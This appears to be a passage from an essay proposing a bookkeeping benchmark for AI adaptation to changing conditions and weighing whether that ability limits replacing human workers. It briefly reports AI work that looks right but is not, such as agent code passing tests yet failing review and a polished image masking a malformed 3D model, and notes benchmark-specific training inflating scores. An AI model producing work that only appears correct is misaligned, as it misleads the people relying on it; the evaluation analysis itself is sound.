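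Each firm needs a familiar version and a changed version that are otherwise identical. Without that comparison, if a system closes the books at 54% of unusual firms, testers can't tell whether the unusual features caused the failures or the accounts were hard to close anyway. AGNI, the pipeline that breaks one assumption behind a working strategy, produces such pairs, but it keeps only changes that defeat the original solution. To estimate performance in an ordinary year, testers should draw the changes from records of real firms, including the many changes that were harmless. A separate set of harsh changes could show where a system fails.

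The changes should arrive during the month, so that the agent has earlier work to repair. METR's test environments mostly stay the same, and AGNI makes its changes before the agent starts. The dates should vary between runs, because a system could otherwise learn to expect trouble halfway through. Some months should have no changes, to show whether the system wastes hours looking for them.

METR's tasks also include every important detail, while *AM-Bench* leaves some out but doesn't answer an agent's questions. In this test, testers would write a complete assignment, delete chosen details, and let a controller answer questions from a fixed list of facts. The controller would answer only what the system asked, and sometimes only after a few hours. Each question would use some of the controller's time, so asking about everything would lower the score. The testers would also have to make sure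 the system could find every limit it is supposed to respect, either in the files or by asking.

Developers would submit the model and its harness before the testers create the simulated firms, so that no developer could prepare for the specific tasks. A developer could still prepare for simulated bookkeeping in general, as some teams did for the games of ARC-AGI-3. The testers should therefore include other occupations, such as payroll or purchasing, and announce them only when submissions close. Developers would have to use the same harness for every occupation.

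The people in the human comparison need to be qualified and to get the same onboarding as the system, including the same time to settle in, because METR's contractors were much slower than its maintainers. Paying them a fixed fee for the month, with a bonus for quality, would avoid rewarding slow work. METR's method times only the people who finish, but failures should count too, because a firm that hires someone takes the risk that the person can't do the job.

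Each system should work through every firm several times, starting over each time, because, as the GPT-5 example shows, a 50% success rate could mean that a system always succeeds at half the firms or that it is unpredictable at all of them. High reliability takes many more trials to establish. A system with a true failure rate of 2% has a 5% chance of succeeding about 150 times in a row, so a perfect record over 150 independent trials only just rules out a higher failure rate with 95% confidence. Repeating the same firm 150 times wouldn't be enough, because every run would leave the same problems untested.

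Finally, the work should continue for weeks, with later tasks that depend on earlier entries and corrections. Testers could then see whether the system keeps what it learned, and whether it still remembers the old software's quirks when an auditor asks about last month. They should also record how long each mistake lasts.

### Working out a score

Suppose the test gives these invented results, where success means completing a task correctly without breaking any limits.

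| | Familiar version | Changed version | Adaptation gap | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 85% | 80% | 5 points | 94% |
| System | 90% | 54% | 36 points | 60% |

People score 85 at familiar firms and 80 at changed ones, so they keep about 94% of their performance when conditions change. The system's score drops from 90 to 54, so it keeps 60%. The system would come out 5 points ahead of people on a test that used only familiar firms, even though it scores 26 points below them at changed firms.

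Whether a firm should prefer the system or people depends on how often its conditions change. If a fraction q of the work takes place under changed conditions, the system's overall success rate is 90 − 36q percent and the people's is 85 − 5q percent. The system does better when q is below 5/31, or about 16%, and people do better when it is above that. This assumes that all failures are equally harmful, which is unlikely if the system's failures are harder to notice.

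The share of performance a system keeps can be misleading without the actual scores. A system that falls from 20% to 19% keeps 95% of its performance but is useless in both versions. The adaptation gap has the same weakness, since a system that never succeeds has no gap. A sensible standard would therefore require the system to match people in both versions. In this example, it would have to reach 80% at changed firms, and improvement at familiar firms wouldn't make up for a shortfall there.

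Testers should report serious breaches, such as a large payment to a fraudster, separately, because an average would hide them. They could also add a third version in which the model is told about the change, as Singh and colleagues did, to distinguish failures to notice the change from failures to cope with it.

Small tests can establish large gaps but not small ones. With 100 independent tasks in each version, the 95% margin of error on the system's gap is about 11 points, so a gap of 36 is clearly real. The margin on the people's gap is about 10 points, so their 5-point drop could be due to chance. To measure the people's drop to within 3 points, the testers would need roughly 1,200 results per version. Using matched firms reduces that number somewhat, but one person can't do both versions of a firm, because the first would reveal most of the second.

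### Paying for it, grading it and keeping it secret

Those numbers make the human comparison expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that two human attempts at each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take more than 3,200 hours and could easily cost over a million dollars. The bookkeeping test would take 19,200 hours, with 20 firms, two versions of each firm, three people per version and a 160-hour month for each person. Bookkeepers cost less than the specialists that METR needs, but even at $50 an hour their pay would come to $960,000, not including the cost of building the firms. If each month contained 20 graded tasks, the test would produce 1,200 results per version. These would provide less information than 1,200 independent results, because a person who misunderstands the software on one task will probably misunderstand it on later tasks too.

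The testers could reuse the human results for every new model as long as the firms stay secret, which would spread the cost. Speeding up the clock would cost even less, but it would put people at a disadvantage, as in *CoworkerBench*, whose simulated workdays ran eight times faster than normal. A reasonable compromise might be to test people on a random sample of the firms and accept a wider margin of error in the human results.

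A program could do much of the grading, since it can check whether the final balances are right and whether the system changed a closed month. But it can't easily judge whether a question to the controller was sensible or whether a note explains an odd entry clearly, and leaving out these judgments would inflate the scores. METR found that agents scored substantially lower when people judged the work as a whole than with automatic checks.

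People often disagree about such judgements, so it takes considerable effort to get usable ones. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced AI safety researchers to rate research proposals, discuss their disagreements and revise their scores. They kept only the comparisons in which the researchers reported strong confidence, which left 92 pairs of proposals. Even for these pairs, Baig et al. estimate that another researcher would agree with the preferred choice only 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

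The 77% human agreement rate is the realistic ceiling for this kind of test, so the model got a little over a third of the way from guessing to that ceiling. The filtering also removed the close calls, which are common in real work. For the bookkeeping test, at least two accountants should grade each judgement without knowing whether a person or a system made it, and the testers should publish how often the graders agreed. A model could do some of this grading more cheaply, but only after it matches the accountants on a sample, because a weak judge would reward work that merely looks careful.

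Secrecy is the hardest condition to maintain. According to the METR author's note, any automatically graded task can also serve as a training environment, and AI companies train heavily on such environments. To keep gradable tasks from overstating real ability, a tester therefore has to make them more realistic than the companies' own environments. Private tasks can also leak, because someone has to run the model on them. When METR tests open models on outside companies' servers, it uses only companies that agree to keep none of the data.

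Even if the firms stay secret, a published description of the test would let developers generate thousands of simulated firms whose software changes mid-month. The milestone allows this as general training, but scores might rise much more than performance at work, because the simulated firms would resemble the test more closely than a real workplace. To check for this, testers could leave some kinds of change out of every public description and score them separately. If a system recovered from 90% of the published kinds but only 55% of the unpublished ones, it would mostly have learned to handle the specific kinds of change that were published.

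Outsiders also need a way to check the test. Ghosh, ariG23498 and colleagues (*How to build and maintain an agentic evaluation*, 2026) note that private methods and data are harder for others to scrutinise or build on. The testers could publish each set of firms once they stop using it, along with the graders' decisions and the human results, and let independent auditors examine the current set under confidentiality. Since a new set may be easier or harder than the last, the testers should also run a few older models on it. If an unchanged model scores 8 points higher than the year before, the new firms are easier, and the newer models' gains should be reduced by a similar amount.

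## Whether this ability limits the replacement of human workers

An agent could do badly on such a test and still be useful, because it might enter most invoices correctly and leave the rest to somebody else. Automating a task means that software does one piece of work, such as matching payments to invoices. Replacing a worker means that the firm no longer needs a person in the role. Some people think that AI can already automate many tasks but won't replace many workers until it reaches the milestone. Their argument has four premises:

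1. Much paid work involves unforeseen situations, changing conditions and goals that people only partly state.
2. AI loses more performance under these conditions than people do.
3. Developers can't remove that loss cheaply by training a system for each job.
4. The parts of a job that AI can't do are hard to split off and give to a person.

If all four are true, a firm can't replace its bookkeeper with AI until the milestone is reached. The argument is mainly about work at a computer. By some measures, people can do only about 35% of the tasks in the US economy remotely, according to Epoch AI. Much of the rest requires physical work as well as judgement, so robots would also have to improve.

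### How unpredictable is ordinary work?

*AI can do work. Can it do a job?*, an article in the magazine The Argument, gives the example of a lawyer who is about to settle a dispute between siblings over a trust when the client decides to go to court. The lawyer has to change the whole plan while keeping the client happy and the firm profitable. The article concludes that, for now, AI completes tasks while people pursue goals.

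Email is a more everyday example. AI can write a decent email in seconds, yet people still write many themselves. In a 2025 essay, Epoch AI looked at some real emails to see why. One was about a possible job, and the reply depended on whether the recipient was interested and had time to talk. Another followed up on a conversation about a project, which AI had no record of. These emails take a few minutes to answer, but nobody could answer them well from the text alone.

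Much work is routine, and firms can make it more so. If a firm requires every supplier to submit invoices through the same online form, its bookkeeper will meet far fewer surprises. Factories have long rearranged work in a similar way to suit their machines.

Some exceptions will remain, because suppliers will still dispute bills and tax rules will change. If 2% of a firm's 400 monthly invoices are unusual, somebody who understands the accounts has to deal with eight of them. The premise is plausible in this weaker form, but eight invoices a month don't keep a bookkeeper busy full-time. The examples also don't show how common such work is. To find out, researchers would need detailed records of how people in many occupations spend their days.

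### Do people cope better?

Researchers have measured large drops in AI performance when conditions change, but they have rarely tested people under the same changes. The available comparisons are mixed. People were better than models from 2025 at noticing a changed rule in small grid worlds, but GPT-6 Astra learned most levels of unfamiliar games in fewer moves than people did.

People also fail often. In METR's original study of time horizons, the human testers succeeded on only about half of the hour-long tasks. Epoch AI replies that many of them lacked the right expertise or gave up out of boredom, partly because the pay scheme rewarded moving on to another task. A firm's own bookkeeper, by contrast, knows the subject and can't abandon the accounts out of boredom.

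The article in The Argument cites results from early 2026 on a set of professional tasks called APEX. The latest models completed 78% of the static tasks in law, 66% in medicine, and 64% in both consulting and finance. In another version, agents had to switch between several programs and work with complex files. The best models succeeded at this version about 25% of the time, or 40% after several tries. Their most common failure was losing track of the task as their own work changed the files. The two versions differ in several ways, so the drop doesn't measure adaptation alone. There is also no human score for comparison, and models have improved since.

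The argument also requires that AI do worse than people over the whole job, counting the harm from its mistakes. A larger drop in performance when conditions change is not enough, because AI could still do better overall if it starts from a much higher level or if conditions seldom change. AI is quite likely to do worse at the bookkeeper's job, since agents often fail to notice silent faults or to ask about limits that nobody has mentioned. But this remains a guess until somebody tests qualified people and current systems on the same changing job.

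### Training for one occupation at a time

Developers could try to avoid the problem by training a model on each occupation until little of the work is new to it. The journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026) argues in *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities* that this will be slow for most professions because of the sim-to-real gap. This gap is the difference between the simulation a system practises in and the world it has to work in.

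The company Figure taught a robot to walk by giving it years of simulated practice in a few hours. The real robot could then walk without adjustments. Walking is easy to simulate because the floor doesn't react to the robot. Hammering a nail is harder because the simulation has to model the forces between hand and hammer accurately. If the simulated forces are slightly wrong, the robot may learn a grip that works only in the simulation.

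Programming and mathematics, like walking, can be simulated accurately. A programming language has exact rules, and a proof checker accepts or rejects a proof in training just as it does in real use. But almost every office job involves other people, whom Lee considers almost impossible to simulate. Robotics companies that can't simulate a task have to pay people to produce examples, or put a mediocre robot to work and let it improve by trial and error. Both are slower and more expensive than simulation, and Lee thinks AI companies face similar difficulties with office work. He therefore doubts the common expectation that AI will massively disrupt other professions in 2027 or 2028.

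The opposing view is that companies can profitably bring most occupations into the training distribution, one by one. Mercor (2025), which sells training data and so has an interest in the question, compares the one-time cost of teaching a model to file tax returns with the cost of filing a single return, which people pay millions of times.

The arithmetic supports this view for common occupations. Suppose it costs $200 million to prepare a model for bookkeeping, and 500,000 bookkeepers earn $50,000 a year each. Together they earn $25 billion a year, so the preparation would cost about three days of their wages. For an occupation with only 1,000 people at the same salary, it would cost four years of wages. Companies might therefore delay preparing models for rare occupations, but most people don't work in those occupations.

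The two sides disagree partly because "job" can mean an occupation or a position at one firm. Training on bookkeeping can teach a model how accruals work and what most controllers want, but not the habits of a particular controller or the quirks of software that the firm will buy next year. The model has to learn those on the job. Broad training may help it do so, but the model would still need the ability to learn on the job.

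Lee may also be too pessimistic about simulating people. A language model can play a customer or a controller, and researchers already use simulated users to test agents. But the problem with the hammer could arise here too. If the simulated controller always gives prompt and complete answers, an agent may learn to depend on them.

Real people also do things that the designers of a simulation might not think of. The Argument describes an experiment by Anthropic, which let its model Claude run an office vending machine as a small business. Employees talked the agent into stocking tungsten cubes and got free goods by claiming to have discount codes. The business lost money for months. Anthropic then added a second agent as chief executive. This eventually helped the business make a profit, although the second agent also let excessive refunds through.

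The experiment supports Lee's view that dealing with people is hard to prepare for. But Anthropic made progress by running the business and reorganising the agents, without a perfect simulation of its staff. The sim-to-real gap is therefore a better reason to expect slow progress than no progress. A direct test would be to train agents on simulated customers, then compare their performance with simulated and real customers. If the difference is small, Lee's argument would be much weaker.

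### The part left for a person

Even if AI can't do a whole job, it might do most of it and leave the rest to a person. Suppose it does a share f of the work, s times as fast as a person would, and a person then does the rest at the usual speed. The whole job gets faster by a factor of

speed-up = 1 / [(1 − f) + f/s]

Computer engineers know this formula as Amdahl's law. If AI does 90% of a 40-hour job ten times faster than a person, its share takes 3.6 hours instead of 36. The person still needs four hours for the rest, so the job takes 7.6 hours, a speed-up of about 5.3. If AI does 99% of the work, the job takes 4.36 hours, a speed-up of about 9.2. In the 90% case, the speed-up couldn't exceed 10 even if the AI took no time, because the person would still need four hours.

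These figures assume that the AI's work is correct or that its mistakes are obvious. If its mistakes aren't obvious, someone has to check all of its work. Let c be the time needed to check a piece of work, as a share of the time a person would need to do it. Checking then adds f × c to the denominator of the formula. The table shows the result if checking takes a quarter as long as doing the work.

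| Share of the work AI does | Speed-up without checking | Speed-up if a person checks everything |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5.3 | 2.4 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 2.8 |

If a person must check all of the AI's work, raising the AI's share from 90% to 99% saves little extra time. It would help more if the AI could flag its own failures. Suppose it does 90% of the work and reliably flags a tenth of that work as doubtful, which a person then redoes. The job takes 11.2 hours, a speed-up of about 3.6 times, which saves more time than a system that does 99% of the work but needs full checking.

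Automatic checks don't always catch silent failures. When METR ran an agent on a few real software tasks in 2025, the agent's code often passed all the tests but very rarely passed a manual review, though models are much better now.

The largest weakness in the argument is that a firm can cut jobs without replacing any one person completely. In the example with 90% automation and full checking, each job still needs 13 hours of human work a week, four for the work that isn't automated and nine for checking. A firm with ten bookkeepers would need 130 hours a week, which is the work of between three and four people, so it could let at least six go.

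In practice, the remaining work is harder to divide among people than this. Someone who takes over a disputed invoice has to find out what the supplier agreed to and what the agent has already done. If each job produces 20 such cases a week and catching up on each one takes half an hour, the human work per job rises from 13 hours a week to 23. The firm then needs about six people instead of ten. The difficulty of splitting a job therefore reduces the number of jobs lost, but doesn't bring it to zero.

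Making work cheaper can also increase demand for it. The Argument gives the example of cash machines, which made banking services cheaper, so banks opened more branches and employed more tellers overall. The tellers counted less money and spent more time selling services. The article also cites mixed evidence on AI. In the professions most exposed to it, employment among people aged 22 to 25 fell by 16% relative to the least exposed. But other research found that job growth across all ages had risen by one percentage point in highly exposed industries relative to less exposed ones. This could be because beginners mostly do tasks that a manager has already split off, but there could be other causes.

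A firm may therefore have to wait for the milestone before it can run a department with nobody who knows the work, but it can reduce the department's staff much sooner.

### Freelance projects

Freelance work is a good place to look for early replacement, because the client has already separated it from other work, described it and collected the necessary files. The Remote Labor Index tests how much of this work AI can do. According to The Decoder, the index contains 240 projects from 358 verified freelancers, worth $144,000 in total, or an average of $600 each. The projects include architecture, product design, animation, audio, data analysis and web apps. One client wants a roughly 60-second animated advertisement for a tree-care company and supplies only the voiceover.

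A paid professional has already completed each project. Human judges compare the AI's version with the professional's, and the automation rate is the share of projects on which they judge the AI's version to be at least as good. The figures up to July 2026 come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, and those for November come from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

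| Reported | System | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Best agent at launch | 2.5% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 | about 21% each |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

In 13 months the best result rose from 6 of 240 projects to about 99. Some of the improvement came from better harnesses. For the July results, the Center for AI Safety gave agents a desktop with more than 30 professional programs and up to 24 hours per project. It also added a second agent that criticised the work as a demanding client would, until it accepted the work or the budget ran out.

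No program can fully grade an advertisement or a ring design, so this rise is evidence against the idea that AI improves only where a computer can check the answer. It is weaker evidence about changing conditions and unstated goals, because the brief is fixed, the work ends with one delivery, and the client doesn't switch software partway through. A high automation rate would show that AI can replace people on separate, well-described projects, which is consistent with the four-premise argument.

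The index also shows how much it can matter to check an AI's work. One client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered a good-looking picture made with an image generator, but its actual 3D model was crude and malformed, which a client would have noticed only by opening it.

The Center for AI Safety tried to automate the judging with an agent that opened both versions and compared them. After it tuned this judge on older models, the judge's average pass rate for those models matched that of human judges. But the automated judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human judges passed 6.25%. Out of 240 projects, that is about 43 compared with 15, so a client who trusted the automated judge would have accepted at least 28 projects that human judges considered worse than the professional's work. The automated judge still ranked the models in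 roughly the right order, so it is useful for tracking progress.

Projects that took the professionals longer were no harder for the models. The models still could not do some quick jobs, such as transcribing music or trying out a real-time game, but they finished in minutes some digital art and coding that takes people hours. Time horizons are based on the assumption that longer tasks are harder, so they are a poor measure of AI ability on this kind of work, and an employer can't tell from the length of a job whether AI can do it.

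### Research inside the AI companies

Unlike most employers, AI companies know the technology well and can give their agents whatever access they need. If slow adoption were the only obstacle to replacing human workers, agents should already do nearly all of the work at these companies.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates how often the company's agents complete research tasks without help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that the estimated success rate on tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. The rate also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users.

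Monitoring may have the higher success rate because most training runs need little intervention, while code that serves many users at once has to fit into a large existing system. The order is otherwise surprising, because monitoring means watching for unforeseen problems, which should be hard for AI if such problems are its weakness, and code is relatively easy to check. The success rates would be more informative if OpenAI separated uneventful runs from those in which something went wrong.

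People also still decide what the work is for. Fortune (2026) reported that in September, more than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI's staff set the research priorities, judged which ideas to pursue and decided whether to release a system. Some researchers spend as much as $23,000 a day on coding agents, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026). A company that spends this much on agents while keeping the researchers who direct them must think the researchers add a lot.

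METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined the effect of AI assistance on a whole company's progress. METR staff spent 11 weeks studying internal data and held about 15 interviews. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the central estimate as 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

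*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is weak evidence against the premise that the human part of a job holds back the whole. If people had to do the last 10% of research unaided, research could speed up at most tenfold, and that limit would barely be visible at a twofold speed-up. Research also depends on computing power and on waiting for experiments, which this simple calculation leaves out.

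Outsiders can't examine this finding closely either. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that this included the analysis of possible bottlenecks. Much of the remaining evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, and Kinniment and colleagues found that models still lag on tasks that need judgement.

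Even so, faster research could bring the milestone closer. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) writes that if the acceleration compounds, simple extrapolation implies AI far beyond human ability within a year. This extrapolates a long way from a doubling that METR itself considers highly uncertain. But it shows how workers could have little time to prepare even if the argument is right about what holds AI back.

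### When firms are the obstacle

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, doubts that the replacement of workers depends on any technical milestone. He compares AI with electricity. After discovering its principles, people still had to turn it into useful products and work out how to use them. He concludes that nothing a company achieves in a laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work, although he expects jobs to change radically. He allows that AI that improves itself could break this historical pattern.

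Much of this is compatible with the four premises. The premises imply that firms can't replace whole workers before the milestone, but not that firms will do so immediately afterwards. A paper for the Carnegie Endowment contrasts the "alarmed", who expect AI to replace much white-collar labour over roughly the next decade, with the "patient", who expect gradual change. Someone who accepts all four premises could belong to either group, depending on when they expect the milestone and how quickly they think firms would respond.

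However, reaching the milestone could speed up adoption. Electric motors were of limited use until factory owners rearranged their buildings. A system that could learn an unfamiliar job, ask sensible questions and adapt to changes would fit into a firm much as a new employee does, so the firm would have less to reorganise. Narayanan's comparison with electric motors is therefore more convincing for today's AI than for AI that has reached the milestone.

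Some obstacles would remain. The Argument gives the example of a doctor's office that wants AI to schedule appointments. Using AI to handle patients' records requires permission under American privacy law, and a better model won't necessarily speed that up. Liability is another obstacle, because a firm needs to know who will be responsible if a set of accounts is wrong, and a developer may not want to be. Speeding up one worker can also move the delay elsewhere. For example, a journalist who writes three more articles a week needs editors who can keep up.

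Companies' reluctance to trust AI agents is partly habit and partly a sensible response to unreliable systems. Pethokoukis (2026), in *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*, argues that another record for autonomous work won't by itself persuade American companies to hand over control. This caution is reasonable when a firm can't tell which parts of an agent's work are wrong. It would be harder to defend if agents made fewer serious mistakes than the staff and the firm still checked every entry.

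Epoch AI wrote its 2025 essay to explain why models that could do hour-long tasks hadn't automated most hour-long work. Part of its explanation is that time horizons vary between fields and shrink sharply when a firm needs high reliability. Both points concern what AI can do, so they are consistent with the milestone argument. The essay also says that real tasks are bundled with others and depend on context that AI often lacks.

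Failures caused by missing context are harder to classify. An AI that didn't hear a conversation can't know what people agreed, but neither could an employee who missed the meeting. The firm could record its meetings, though this would somewhat reduce privacy and security. If the AI had the recording and still didn't connect it with this month's accounts, the failure would be due to a limit in its ability.

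### Telling the two explanations apart

If AI can't cope with new conditions, firms will keep most of their staff for now. They will also do so if they haven't yet adapted to using AI, so employment figures alone can't show which explanation is right. A better measure is how often people have to correct an AI agent at a firm that has already adapted, especially after conditions change.

Researchers could recruit firms that want to use an agent and randomly assign half of them to give it the same access, permissions and onboarding as a new employee, along with records of relevant meetings. The other firms would add the agent to their existing procedures. For several months, the researchers would log each human intervention and the reason for it, and do the same for newly hired people.

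Suppose that, at the adapted firms, an agent needs two corrections in a quiet month and 15 in a month when the software changes, while a new employee needs three and five. The agent handles change poorly even with better access, so its own ability is the limit. If the agent needs only two and three corrections but the firm still requires somebody to approve every payment, the firm's approval rule is the obstacle. If the agent does well at the adapted firms and badly at the others, most of the difficulty came from missing context.

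An approval in the log shouldn't count as proof that the work was right, because people often approve an agent's requests without much thought. Independent accountants would also need to check a sample of the results blind.

New companies provide a less controlled version of the same test, since they have no old procedures to defend. If AI can handle new and changing conditions and older firms are merely slow to adopt it, start-ups in lightly regulated industries should be able to run their accounts, purchasing and customer service with almost no staff, and undercut their competitors. If start-ups keep hiring people for these jobs, the limit is more likely to be AI's ability than slow adoption.

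OpenAI has already adapted almost fully to using AI, but in October its agents still failed or needed help on 54% of research tasks that take a person two to four hours. Slow adoption is a poor explanation for most of those cases. It may better explain the situation in the wider software industry, where Lee sees no sign of the mass unemployment many people expected once models could program as well as people.
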